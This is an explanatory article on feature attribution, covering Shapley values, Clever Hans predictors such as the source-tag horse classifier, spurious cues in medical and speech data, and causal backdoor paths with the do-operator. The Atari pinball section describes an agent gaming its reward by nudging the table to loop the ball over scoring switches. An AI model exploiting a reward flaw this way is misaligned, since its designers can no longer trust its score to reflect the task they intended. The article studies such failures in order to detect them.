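# Clever Hans predictors, backdoor paths and marginal sampling in feature attribution

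## Feature attribution and spurious correlation

Feature attribution explains a single numerical output of a machine-learning model by measuring how much each input variable contributed to it. A bank can use it to tell applicants which entries on a loan form counted against them. A hospital can use it to check whether a diagnostic model responds to the lungs in an X-ray or to something else in the image. Such checks matter because models often learn correlations that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. An attribution can also misdescribe the model, and may then hide such a correlation or report one that does not affect the output.

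### Models and features

For attribution, a trained model is a function f, whether it is a neural network or a collection of decision trees. Its input is a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d). A feature is one input variable, such as a pixel, a blood value, a patient's age, or the presence of a tag in a photo. The output f(x) is a number, such as a score for "horse" or a predicted risk of default. A capital X stands for a feature as it varies across the data, and a lowercase x stands for its value in one particular input.

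Developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm learns f by adjusting it until its average error on those examples is small. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. They use the well-known example of a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels in the desert, so a function of the background colour does well on the training photos but labels a cow on sand "camel". The developer wanted a different function but supplied only images and labels, which do not specify what makes an animal a cow.

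### Spurious correlations

The background colour is a cue, meaning a feature or image property that may correlate with the label without being part of the task. Its association with the label is a spurious correlation, which exists in the training data but may not hold where people use the model.

Statisticians use the word more strictly, calling a correlation spurious if it is not causal and arises by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range and night-time light are correlated, although changing the tide would not change the light. Someone could still predict the tides fairly well from the light, so a lack of causation does not settle whether a model may use a correlation. In a first sample of 65 machine-learning papers, Bell and Wang found very few that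 relied on a causal definition. Researchers more often ask practical questions, such as whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it carries over to new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm.

A 2024 survey from Darmstadt, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, defines spurious correlations relative to a task. Once someone decides which features are relevant to the task, any correlation between the label and another feature counts as spurious. For example, the water in the background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance. Sorting the same photos by habitat would make the water relevant and the birds' plumage irrelevant.

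The survey also separates spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when every waterbird photo in a collection has a photographer's signature and no landbird photo does.

The strength of the correlation does not matter here. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label. The Darmstadt survey objects to such definitions because a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious, as with the signature. The objection seems right, because a perfect match in the training set does not guarantee a match in photos from elsewhere.

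Training favours such cues even when relevant features are present, partly because the algorithm minimises the average error. Ye and colleagues note that training will favour a cue that correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the relevant features, and that the resulting model can have a low average error but a very high error on the minority of examples where the cue and label disagree. When the relevant features are noisier than the cue, the cue can also be the better predictor on the available data.

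Bell and Wang cite a case from medicine, as do Ye and colleagues. Researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several American hospitals, and found that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears at the edge of the image. Both the token's position and the share of patients with pneumonia differed between hospitals.

### Splitting an output among the features

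The researchers in that study examined heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered for the output. A heatmap is one way to display an attribution. To say exactly what the attribution's scores mean, one has to say what the output is being compared with.

Take a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. The obvious score for feature i is βᵢxᵢ, its term in the sum. But as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, observe, this tacitly compares xᵢ with zero, and zero may be an odd thing to compare a blood pressure with. A more useful yardstick is the average output over the data, E[f(X)]. An attribution is then a set of scores φ₁, …, φ_d that split the difference:

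φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

In a linear model with independent features, the score is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). An applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for income, however large the coefficient. A score is negative when the feature lowered the output.

Most models in use have no coefficients to read off like this. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 existing methods that simulate the removal of features and record how the model's behaviour changes. Removing one feature at a time is not enough, because a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. Suppose f is 1 when at least one of two alarms is on and 0 otherwise, and both are on. Switching off either alarm alone changes nothing, so each would get a score of zero, although together they account for the whole output.

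### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of this form in 1953, in the theory of cooperative games. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The profit when exactly the group S comes to work is v(S), and the problem is to divide the total profit among the employees, given v(S) for every possible group. Shapley imagined the employees arriving one by one, credited each with the resulting rise in profit, and averaged each employee's credit over all orders of arrival.

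For a model, the features take the place of the employees. The value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. With nothing known, v(∅) is the average output E[f(X)]; with everything known, v is f(x). The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins those in S. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order of all d features, exactly the members of S come before i.

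Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Two independent features each take the value 1 or 2, and the model is f = x₁ + x₂. Let X₁ be 2 in half of all cases and X₂ be 2 in nine cases out of ten. Their means are 1.5 and 1.9, and the average output is 3.4. The input to explain is (2, 2), with output 4, which leaves 0.6 to split. The value function has four entries:

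- v(∅) = 1.5 + 1.9 = 3.4
- v({1}) = 2 + 1.9 = 3.9
- v({2}) = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5
- v({1, 2}) = 2 + 2 = 4

Revealing X₁ first raises the expected output by 0.5, and revealing X₂ next adds 0.1. Each feature adds the same amount in the reverse order, so φ₁ = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0.1, which sum to 0.6.

The order makes no difference here because the model adds its features. If the model multiplies them instead, so that f = x₁x₂, the four entries become 2.85, 3.8, 3 and 4. X₁ then contributes 0.95 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, an average of 0.975. X₂ contributes 0.15 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, an average of 0.175.

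Sundararajan and Najmi consider the unequal scores in the additive case a defect, because the model treats both features alike and both have the value 2. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) disagree in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that a value farther from its mean does more to push the output away from the average. In this case, 2 is typical for X₂ but less typical for X₁. Their argument is stronger if the goal is to explain the output's distance from the average.

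The method became popular because of a uniqueness theorem, which says that only one formula has the four properties Shapley required. The scores must add up to the total. Two players that are interchangeable in v must get equal scores, and a player who never changes v must get zero. When two games are added together, their scores must add too. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used concepts from coalitional games to explain single predictions, with a sampling method to keep the computation manageable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then showed that a similar theorem covers a class of existing attribution methods, and released the software package SHAP, which made Shapley values a standard tool. The main practical obstacle is the number of sets S, which doubles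 with each added feature. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software has to approximate the scores or exploit the structure of the model.

### What it means not to know a feature

The theorem assumes that v is already defined. A company can in principle observe its profit on a day when someone stays at home, but most models, such as a function of income and age, cannot run with an input missing. To compute v(S), one therefore has to substitute values for the features outside S, and Shapley's four properties do not determine which values to use.

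One could replace the missing values with a fixed value such as zero. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting scores can be arbitrary, using a linear model that has gender among its features. Under one coding of gender, being male gets a score of 0. When they swap the two codes and adjust the model so that it computes the same function, being male gets −10. A more common method is to draw the missing values from the data and average the model's outputs. The draws may or may not depend on the values of the known features. The two kinds of draw are equivalent when the features are independent, which is why the calculation above did not require choosing between them. When the features are correlated, they generally give different values of v and so different scores for the same output of the same model.

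Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of results makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". That is too harsh if they mean that the theorem fails, because each value function v still has only one Shapley value. But they are right that the theorem doesn't determine which v to use. They also point out that the four properties concern v, whereas the person who wants an explanation cares about the model f. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero, but one that never changes f's output may not, depending on how one fills in the values of missing features.

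### The tag and the horse

A small example is enough to bring the two subjects together. A collection of photos has two features. T is 1 if the photo carries a source tag, a line of text naming where it came from, and H is 1 if a horse is visible. The task is to recognise horses. The photos divide as follows:

| | Horse (H = 1) | No horse (H = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Tag (T = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No tag (T = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

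Half the photos have a tag and half show a horse, but 80% of the tagged photos show a horse, compared with 20% of the untagged ones. If tag and horse were independent, every cell would be 0.25. The correlation is spurious because a tag has nothing to do with what a horse looks like, and another collection may have no tags. This example simplifies a real case in which researchers found that an image classifier relied on such a tag.

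One possible model computes f = t and ignores the horse; another computes f = h and ignores the tag. They give the same output on the 80% of photos that have both a tag and a horse or neither. As a horse detector, f = h is always right in this collection, while f = t is right only on that 80%. A real network, however, has to work out from pixels whether there is a horse, and if it gets this wrong on more than one photo in five, the tag is the better predictor on these data.

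The 80% figure does not show how f = t fails. The model is wrong on every horse without a tag and on every tagged photo without a horse. On a collection without tags, it would return 0 for every photo and miss all the horses. The fault is in the model, which relies on the wrong cue. A model that gets its test answers right in this way is called a Clever Hans predictor.

An explanation can also be wrong by crediting a cue that the model does not use. The models f = t and f = h both have an average output of 0.5, and both return 1 for a photo with a tag and a horse, so an attribution has 0.5 to split between T and H. If it gives any of that 0.5 to the horse when the model is f = t, or to the tag when the model is f = h, it credits something that has no influence on the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this problem with real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*.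 They trained a linear model that predicted deaths within five years without using body mass index, but one common kind of Shapley value still gave body mass index credit.

The model, the attribution, or both can be faulty. If the model is f = t and the attribution gives the full 0.5 to the tag, the model is bad but the attribution is correct. If the model is f = h and the attribution gives credit to the tag, someone may throw out a model that works. If the model is f = t and the attribution shifts credit from the tag to the horse, the model looks sounder than it is, and someone may use it on photos that have no tags.

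## Clever Hans predictors

Clever Hans predictors, such as f = t, are named after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic. The experiments that explained the horse's answers also show how to test a model.

### The horse

Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans seemed able to add, read, work out dates and recognise musical notes. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks and found none. Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a secret signal seem unlikely.

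Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst ran experiments that October and November and published them in German in 1907 (translated into English as *Clever Hans*, Pfungst, 1911). He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner had not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing both numbers.

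Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. He was evidently relying on a visual cue, and Pfungst eventually traced it to the questioners' own movements. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped.

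As long as the questioner knew the answer, the questioner's head jerked when Hans reached the right number, so correct answers alone could not show which of the two Hans was following. The tests with strangers had proved little because the strangers also knew the answers and moved their heads. Pfungst separated the two by using questioners who did not know the answer, which broke the link between the movement and the right number, and by using blinders, which hid the movement from Hans.

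His most direct test was to make the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed still until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. Setting a variable to a chosen value, instead of observing the value it takes, is called an intervention. The next section introduces a notation for it.

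### A source tag on horse photos

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a similar case in an image classifier. They examined two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos with 20 object classes. One model used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. The other was a deep neural network trained first on other images and then on PASCAL VOC. Both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as "horse", "car" and "train".

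To see which pixels mattered, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts with the model's output and passes it back through the layers until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to j's activation. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to f(x), whereas Shapley values add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output.

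The neural network's heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider, but on some photos the Fisher-vector model's heatmap was brightest over a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag. Nobody had noticed, because people seldom look through ten thousand training images.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photos. Cutting the tag out of horse photos greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's "horse" decision but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari that the Fisher-vector model had classified correctly changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because, like Pfungst's deliberate movements, they change only the cue.

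It helps to test a model both by cutting the tag out of a horse photo and by pasting a tag onto a photo without a horse. A model that outputs 1 if a photo has a tag, a horse, or both is right 90% of the time in the tag-and-horse collection. Cutting out the tag doesn't change this model's output, because the horse is still there, so only pasting one in exposes its reliance on the tag.

### Sorting heatmaps by computer

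Studying thousands of heatmaps one at a time is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for each image of interest and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. A clustering algorithm then groups similar heatmaps. It also uses the similarities to compute a list of numbers called eigenvalues. A large jump between successive eigenvalues indicates that the heatmaps fall into well-separated groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

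SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's heatmaps for the horse photos. The relevant pixels lay on a horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding in another. The other two groups centred on the source tag, one in portrait photos and one in landscape photos. The tag presumably formed two groups because its position in the resized heatmap depends on the photo's shape.

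SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had passed the source-tag test. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other photos. Aeroplane photos tend to have sky at the border, so their padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

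A person still has to judge the groups, because the clustering doesn't show that relying on the tag is a mistake while relying on the rider is reasonable. A later section covers how reliably heatmaps reveal such faults in general.

### What counts as a Clever Hans predictor

A Clever Hans predictor gets its test answers right by relying on a spurious cue. To define this reliance, let (c, r) be an input, where c is the cue and r is everything else, and let y be the right answer. The model f relies on the cue for a correct answer f(c, r) = y if some other cue value c′ would give f(c′, r) ≠ y while y remained the right answer. For a photo containing a horse and a tag, we can test this by removing the tag and checking whether the model still answers "horse".

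Changing the tag makes every right answer wrong for f = t and none wrong for f = h. For the model that accepts either a tag or a horse, adding a tag would make the correct answers wrong on photos with neither, which are 0.4 of the 0.9 it gets right, or 44%. Reliance is therefore a matter of degree. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, write the output of a Clever Hans predictor as a function of the spurious features alone. That is too strict, because it would exclude the Fisher-vector classifier, which also recognised horses by the horse and rider.

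**Overfitting.** A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new ones, so it does well in training and badly on held-out data. A Clever Hans predictor does well on both, because developers usually make the test set by setting aside part of the same collection, which has the same tags. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* makes this point about models meant to identify the mutations that drive cancer. The models had learned which genes such mutations occur in, a pattern that improves results on both training and test data.

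Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote, with the word in quotation marks, that the Fisher-vector model had "overfitted" the benchmark. Pathak and colleagues' formula for the failure is a test loss far above the training loss, which is also the usual sign of overfitting. The formula describes a Clever Hans predictor only because they assume that the test data come from a different source, where the cue no longer correlates with the label.

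**Legitimate context.** Hurdles, like the tag, are not part of a horse, and removing them from a photo does not remove the horse. A model that uses them therefore also meets the definition of reliance. An experiment can establish that reliance, but someone has to judge whether the cue is spurious for the task, as with the water behind the waterbirds. Hurdles are useful evidence for sorting a newspaper's sports photos, since horses jump them whoever takes the picture, but they don't help with finding stray horses on a road.

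**Biased data.** A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model does not use. The source tag was in the benchmark, for example, but did not affect the neural network. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that one can guess the answer in a conversational question-answering task up to 84% of the time from cues in the earlier conversation. A model could therefore score well without understanding the question, but the finding does not show that any particular model does so. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that attackers can plant a spurious correlation by tampering with training data, and a model that relies on it is as much a Clever Hans predictor as one that relies on an accidental correlation.

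### A pinball player that never uses the flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a harder case, a neural network that learned to play the Atari game Pinball and scored far above human players. As training went on, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers at all. The network moved the ball close to a switch and then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A physical pinball machine would end the turn after a few hard shoves, but the software's limit on nudging was too loose to prevent this.

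They list this "game loophole" next to the source tag and the padding. This grouping is defensible because the network gets a high score by a method that would fail on a real table, and the score alone does not reveal this. Pathak and colleagues also list reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its reward is computed, as a cause of Clever Hans effects.

The pinball-playing network does not fit the definition of a Clever Hans predictor, because nudging the table causes it to score points. If a programmer tightened the limit on nudging, the best move would change too. By contrast, removing the tag from a photo doesn't change whether it shows a horse. The designers rewarded points when they wanted something closer to ordinary pinball, so the fault is in the goal they set. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that exploiting the nudging mechanism is rational if the score is all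 that counts.

An unexpected strategy can also be a good one. In another Atari game, Breakout, a network's heatmaps shifted during training from the ball and paddle to the corners of the screen as the network learned to dig tunnels there, a strategy that good human players also use.

### Models trained without labels

The source tag misled a model because it correlated with the label "horse". Many newer systems first learn from data without such labels. A foundation model, for example, learns a general representation of images, in which similar images get similar lists of numbers. Developers then build many small classifiers on top of this representation. If it depends on a spurious cue, all of those classifiers can inherit the fault.

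Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested this in the preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, to build a COVID-19 detector for chest X-rays. Their data combined a large collection from the US National Institutes of Health, which had no COVID-19 cases, with a smaller one from GitHub, which had both positive and negative cases. In the training data, 62% of the GitHub images were positive and none of the others were, so an image's source alone was a good clue to the diagnosis.

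The detector reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. It classified every image from the National Institutes of Health correctly. On the GitHub images, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it classified 40% of the healthy patients as positive. The test set had only 25 healthy GitHub patients, so that rate is imprecise, but it is far too high for a diagnostic tool.

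To find the reason, the researchers used BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from written annotations on both images. That fits the errors, because text on GitHub images helps to distinguish the two collections but not sick from healthy patients within the GitHub collection.

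The researchers found the same weakness in CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions from the internet. CLIP represented two photos of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP distinguished eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every photo. The accuracy of classifiers built on two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, hardly changed. However, those models' representations of fish photos responded to the people holding the fish. On a set of photos that all contained people, with the kinds of fish balanced, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR.

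Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the learning algorithm is more to blame than the data. The differences between the models suggest that the algorithm plays a role, since training a model to match pictures to captions rewards it for reading text. But CLIP also learned from a different collection of pictures, so comparing it with the other models cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. In the X-ray case, the way the researchers combined the collections clearly contributed.

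Their last example is an anomaly detector, which has no classes. It learns from images of undamaged products and flags any new image that differs too much from them. One simple detector, which measures the distance between images pixel by pixel, had an F1 score of 0.92 over five kinds of product. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Heatmaps showed that part of the anomaly score came from fine-grained noise in the background. The researchers then switched to a method of shrinking the photos that smooths out such noise. This improved the image quality, but the F1 score fell to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%.

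The preprint presents these as the first findings of Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects, at least in some cases, in every anomaly detector it examined. The preprint's evidence on foundation models is newer.

### Diagnosis from silence

Speech recordings can also reveal the label through how they were made. Researchers hope to detect conditions such as Parkinson's disease from a patient's voice, but clinics record patients and healthy volunteers with different microphones and in different rooms. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a classifier using only the silent parts of the recordings in one widely used collection could identify Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy.

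Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, checked five more collections. They used software to find the stretches without speech, joined them together, and trained a classifier on those alone. They trained the same kind of classifier on the full recordings. They tested both on speakers who were not in the training set, and repeated the test after filtering out background noise. They used three methods to turn sound into features, and the table gives the results for one of them, a speech model called wav2vec 2.0. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, weighted by class size.

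| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | Full recording | Silence | Silence, noise filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

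The clearest sign of a problem comes from TORGO, where classifiers scored higher on silence than on speech with all three kinds of features. Filtering the noise lowered the silence score each time, which suggests that much of the information was in the background. As Jouaiti and Ma note, Schu and colleagues had already found that classifiers trained on TORGO often learn the recording environment. But the test set was only three people, a fifth of the 15 speakers, and the "silence" may include audible breathing, which dysarthria can affect.

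The depression result is weaker than it looks because 209 of the 275 participants did not have depression, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Full recordings scored between 0.66 and 0.75 depending on the features, so a classifier using only silence could match them without doing much better than that baseline. On MDVR-KCL, unfiltered silence did much worse than speech with all three kinds of features, as one would hope. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording took place. The UCLASS result shows that the room is audible in the recordings, but it doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses that information.

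Jouaiti and Ma also computed Shapley values for TORGO and found that features related to loudness mattered most. Loudness depends partly on how far a speaker sits from the microphone, so they adjusted all recordings to the same overall level. The classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92. Either loudness was not the only cue, or the classifier used a different cue once loudness was evened out.

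If a model scores well using only the silent parts of recordings, the collection contains a cue outside the speech. A model trained on full recordings may not rely on that cue, and Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that it accounts for all of the performance. Someone could test such a model by putting the background noise from a patient's recording behind a healthy speaker's voice and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

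## Backdoor paths and the do-operator

Replacing the background noise in a voice recording changes only one feature of the recording. In observational data, features vary together, so a feature can correlate with a model's output without affecting it. Causal graphs show how such correlations arise, and the do-operator expresses what would happen if someone changed only that feature.

### Confounders and backdoor paths

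The moon's phase, which drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. A causal graph shows this with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect:

tidal range ← moon's phase → night-time light

Tags and horses also need a common cause, because a tag does not put a horse in a photo and a horse does not put a tag on one. Suppose that many of the photos come from an archive that specialises in horses and stamps a tag on most of its pictures. Let Z be 1 if a photo comes from the archive and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the model's output. For the sound model f = h, the graph is

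T ← Z → H → Y

The graph has no arrow from T to Y because the model does not use the tag. T and Y are still correlated because a tagged photo probably came from the archive, most archive photos show horses, and the model returns 1 for every horse.

A path is a series of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A backdoor path from T to Y starts with an arrow pointing into T, as this one does. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) explains the name by picturing such a path as entering T through the back door. The term is unrelated to a "backdoor attack" on a model, in which someone plants a hidden trigger.

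Suppose half of the photos come from the archive, where 90% of photos have a tag and 87.5% show a horse. Among photos from elsewhere, 10% have a tag and 12.5% show a horse. Within each half, tags and horses are independent. The share of photos with both is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4, and the shares for the other three combinations also match the original collection.

### Blocking a path

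Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a particular value. Among the archive photos, 87.5% of both the tagged and the untagged ones show a horse. The tag no longer correlates with the output of f = h, because conditioning on Z blocks the path. Conditioning on H also blocks it. Among photos that show a horse, the model returns 1 with or without a tag.

The rule is different for a collider, a variable at which two arrows on the path meet, as in A → C ← B. Under Pearl's definition of blocking, a path with a collider is already blocked, and conditioning on the collider, or on something it causes, can open it. The model that returns 1 for a tag, a horse, or both is an example, since its graph includes T → Y ← H. If all four combinations of tag and horse are equally common in a new collection, tags and horses are independent there. But among the photos for which the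 model returns 1, every untagged photo shows a horse and only half of the tagged ones do, so tags and horses are correlated in that group.

To measure the effect of X on Y, one therefore has to choose carefully which variables to condition on. Pearl's backdoor criterion requires that the chosen variables block every backdoor path from X to Y and that none of them is an effect of X. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, illustrate the second requirement with a drug that affects blood pressure, which in turn affects recovery. Comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure at the end of the study would remove part of the drug's effect along with any confounding.

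### Seeing and doing

Conditioning on T = 1 means selecting the photos that already have a tag. An intervention would put a tag on every photo, wherever the photo came from. Pearl's do-operator denotes this intervention as do(T = 1), though he wrote it as "set" in his 1995 paper. Pfungst intervened on the horse's cue when he stayed bent forward until Hans had tapped 20.

The operator has an exact definition in terms of equations. Each variable in the graph has an equation that determines it from its direct causes and some independent noise:

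- T = a(Z, noise)
- H = b(Z, noise)
- Y = f(T, H)

The intervention do(T = 1) deletes the first equation and replaces T with 1 in the others. On the graph, this removes every arrow pointing into T and keeps the rest. The archive still affects which photos show horses, but it no longer affects which ones have tags.

For f = h, the mean output is 0.8 among tagged photos, because 80% of them show a horse, and 0.2 among untagged photos. If someone stamped a tag on every photo or erased every tag, half of the photos would still show a horse, so the mean output would be 0.5 in either case. The table compares this model with the Clever Hans predictor f = t and with the model that accepts either a tag or a horse.

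| Model | Mean output given T = 1 | Given T = 0 | Under do(T = 1) | Under do(T = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = h | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f = t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tag or horse | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Intervening on the tag changes the mean output by 0 for the sound model and by 1 for the Clever Hans predictor, although the observed means make all three models seem to respond to the tag. For the model that accepts either, the observed difference is 0.8. The tag causes 0.5 of this, and the other 0.3 comes through the archive.

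A model can use the tag and still show a difference of 0, because the tag's effects on different photos can cancel out. For example, a model might return 1 when a photo has both a tag and a horse or has neither, and 0 otherwise. Its mean output is 0.5 under both interventions, although adding or removing a tag reverses its answer on every photo. Comparing the two versions of each photo, as well as the averages, would reveal this effect.

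Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, did this with a trained network. Each image contained one bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The researchers then changed only the colour of the bar in each test image. The network's prediction stayed the same, so the effect of colour was zero. They also tried TCAV, an existing method that scores how much a concept such as "green" matters to a class. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible, although it had given 0 when the colours were balanced between the classes.

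Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably caused TCAV's error. The recolouring leaves little doubt that the network was sound and the explanation was wrong. The researchers could change only the colour because they had made the images themselves. It is much harder to change one concept alone in ordinary photos. To measure how being male affects a "doctor" classifier, for example, one would ideally replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position.

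### The adjustment formula

One can often calculate the result of an intervention without carrying it out. Suppose a model has two features, X₁ and X₂, that share the cause Z, and the aim is to find the mean output when someone sets X₁ to x₁. Eₘ and pₘ denote means and probabilities after the intervention, and E and p denote those in the original data. The derivation follows Pearl, Glymour and Jewell and has four steps.

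1. By definition, E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the mean output after the intervention, Eₘ[Y | x₁].
2. Splitting this mean by the value of X₂ gives Σ Eₘ[Y | x₁, x₂] pₘ(x₂ | x₁), where the sum runs over the values x₂.
3. The intervention has removed the arrow from Z to X₁. The only remaining path between the two features is X₁ → Y ← X₂, and the collider Y blocks it. The features are therefore independent, and pₘ(x₂ | x₁) = pₘ(x₂).
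4. The intervention does not touch the process that produces X₂, so pₘ(x₂) = p(x₂). It does not touch the model either, so Eₘ[Y | x₁, x₂] = E[Y | x₁, x₂].

Together these steps give the backdoor adjustment formula:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂] p(x₂)

Everything on the right comes from the original data. The ordinary conditional mean differs from it in one place:

E[Y | X₁ = x₁] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂] p(x₂ | x₁)

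For f = h, let X₁ be the tag and X₂ the horse. The model outputs 1 with a horse and 0 without. Observing the tag and intervening on it differ only in how they weight these outputs. Intervening uses p(h), which is 0.5 for each value, and gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Observing uses p(h | T = 1) and gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8.

That choice can reverse a conclusion. In a textbook example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 700 patients decide whether to take a drug. About 78% of those who take it recover, compared with 83% of those who do not, so the drug looks harmful. But recovery is more common with the drug among both men (93% with it, 87% without) and women (73% with it, 69% without). The overall comparison is reversed because women take the drug more often than men and recover less often whether they take it or not. Men make up 51% of the patients, and weighting the rates for men and women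 by their shares of all patients gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does.

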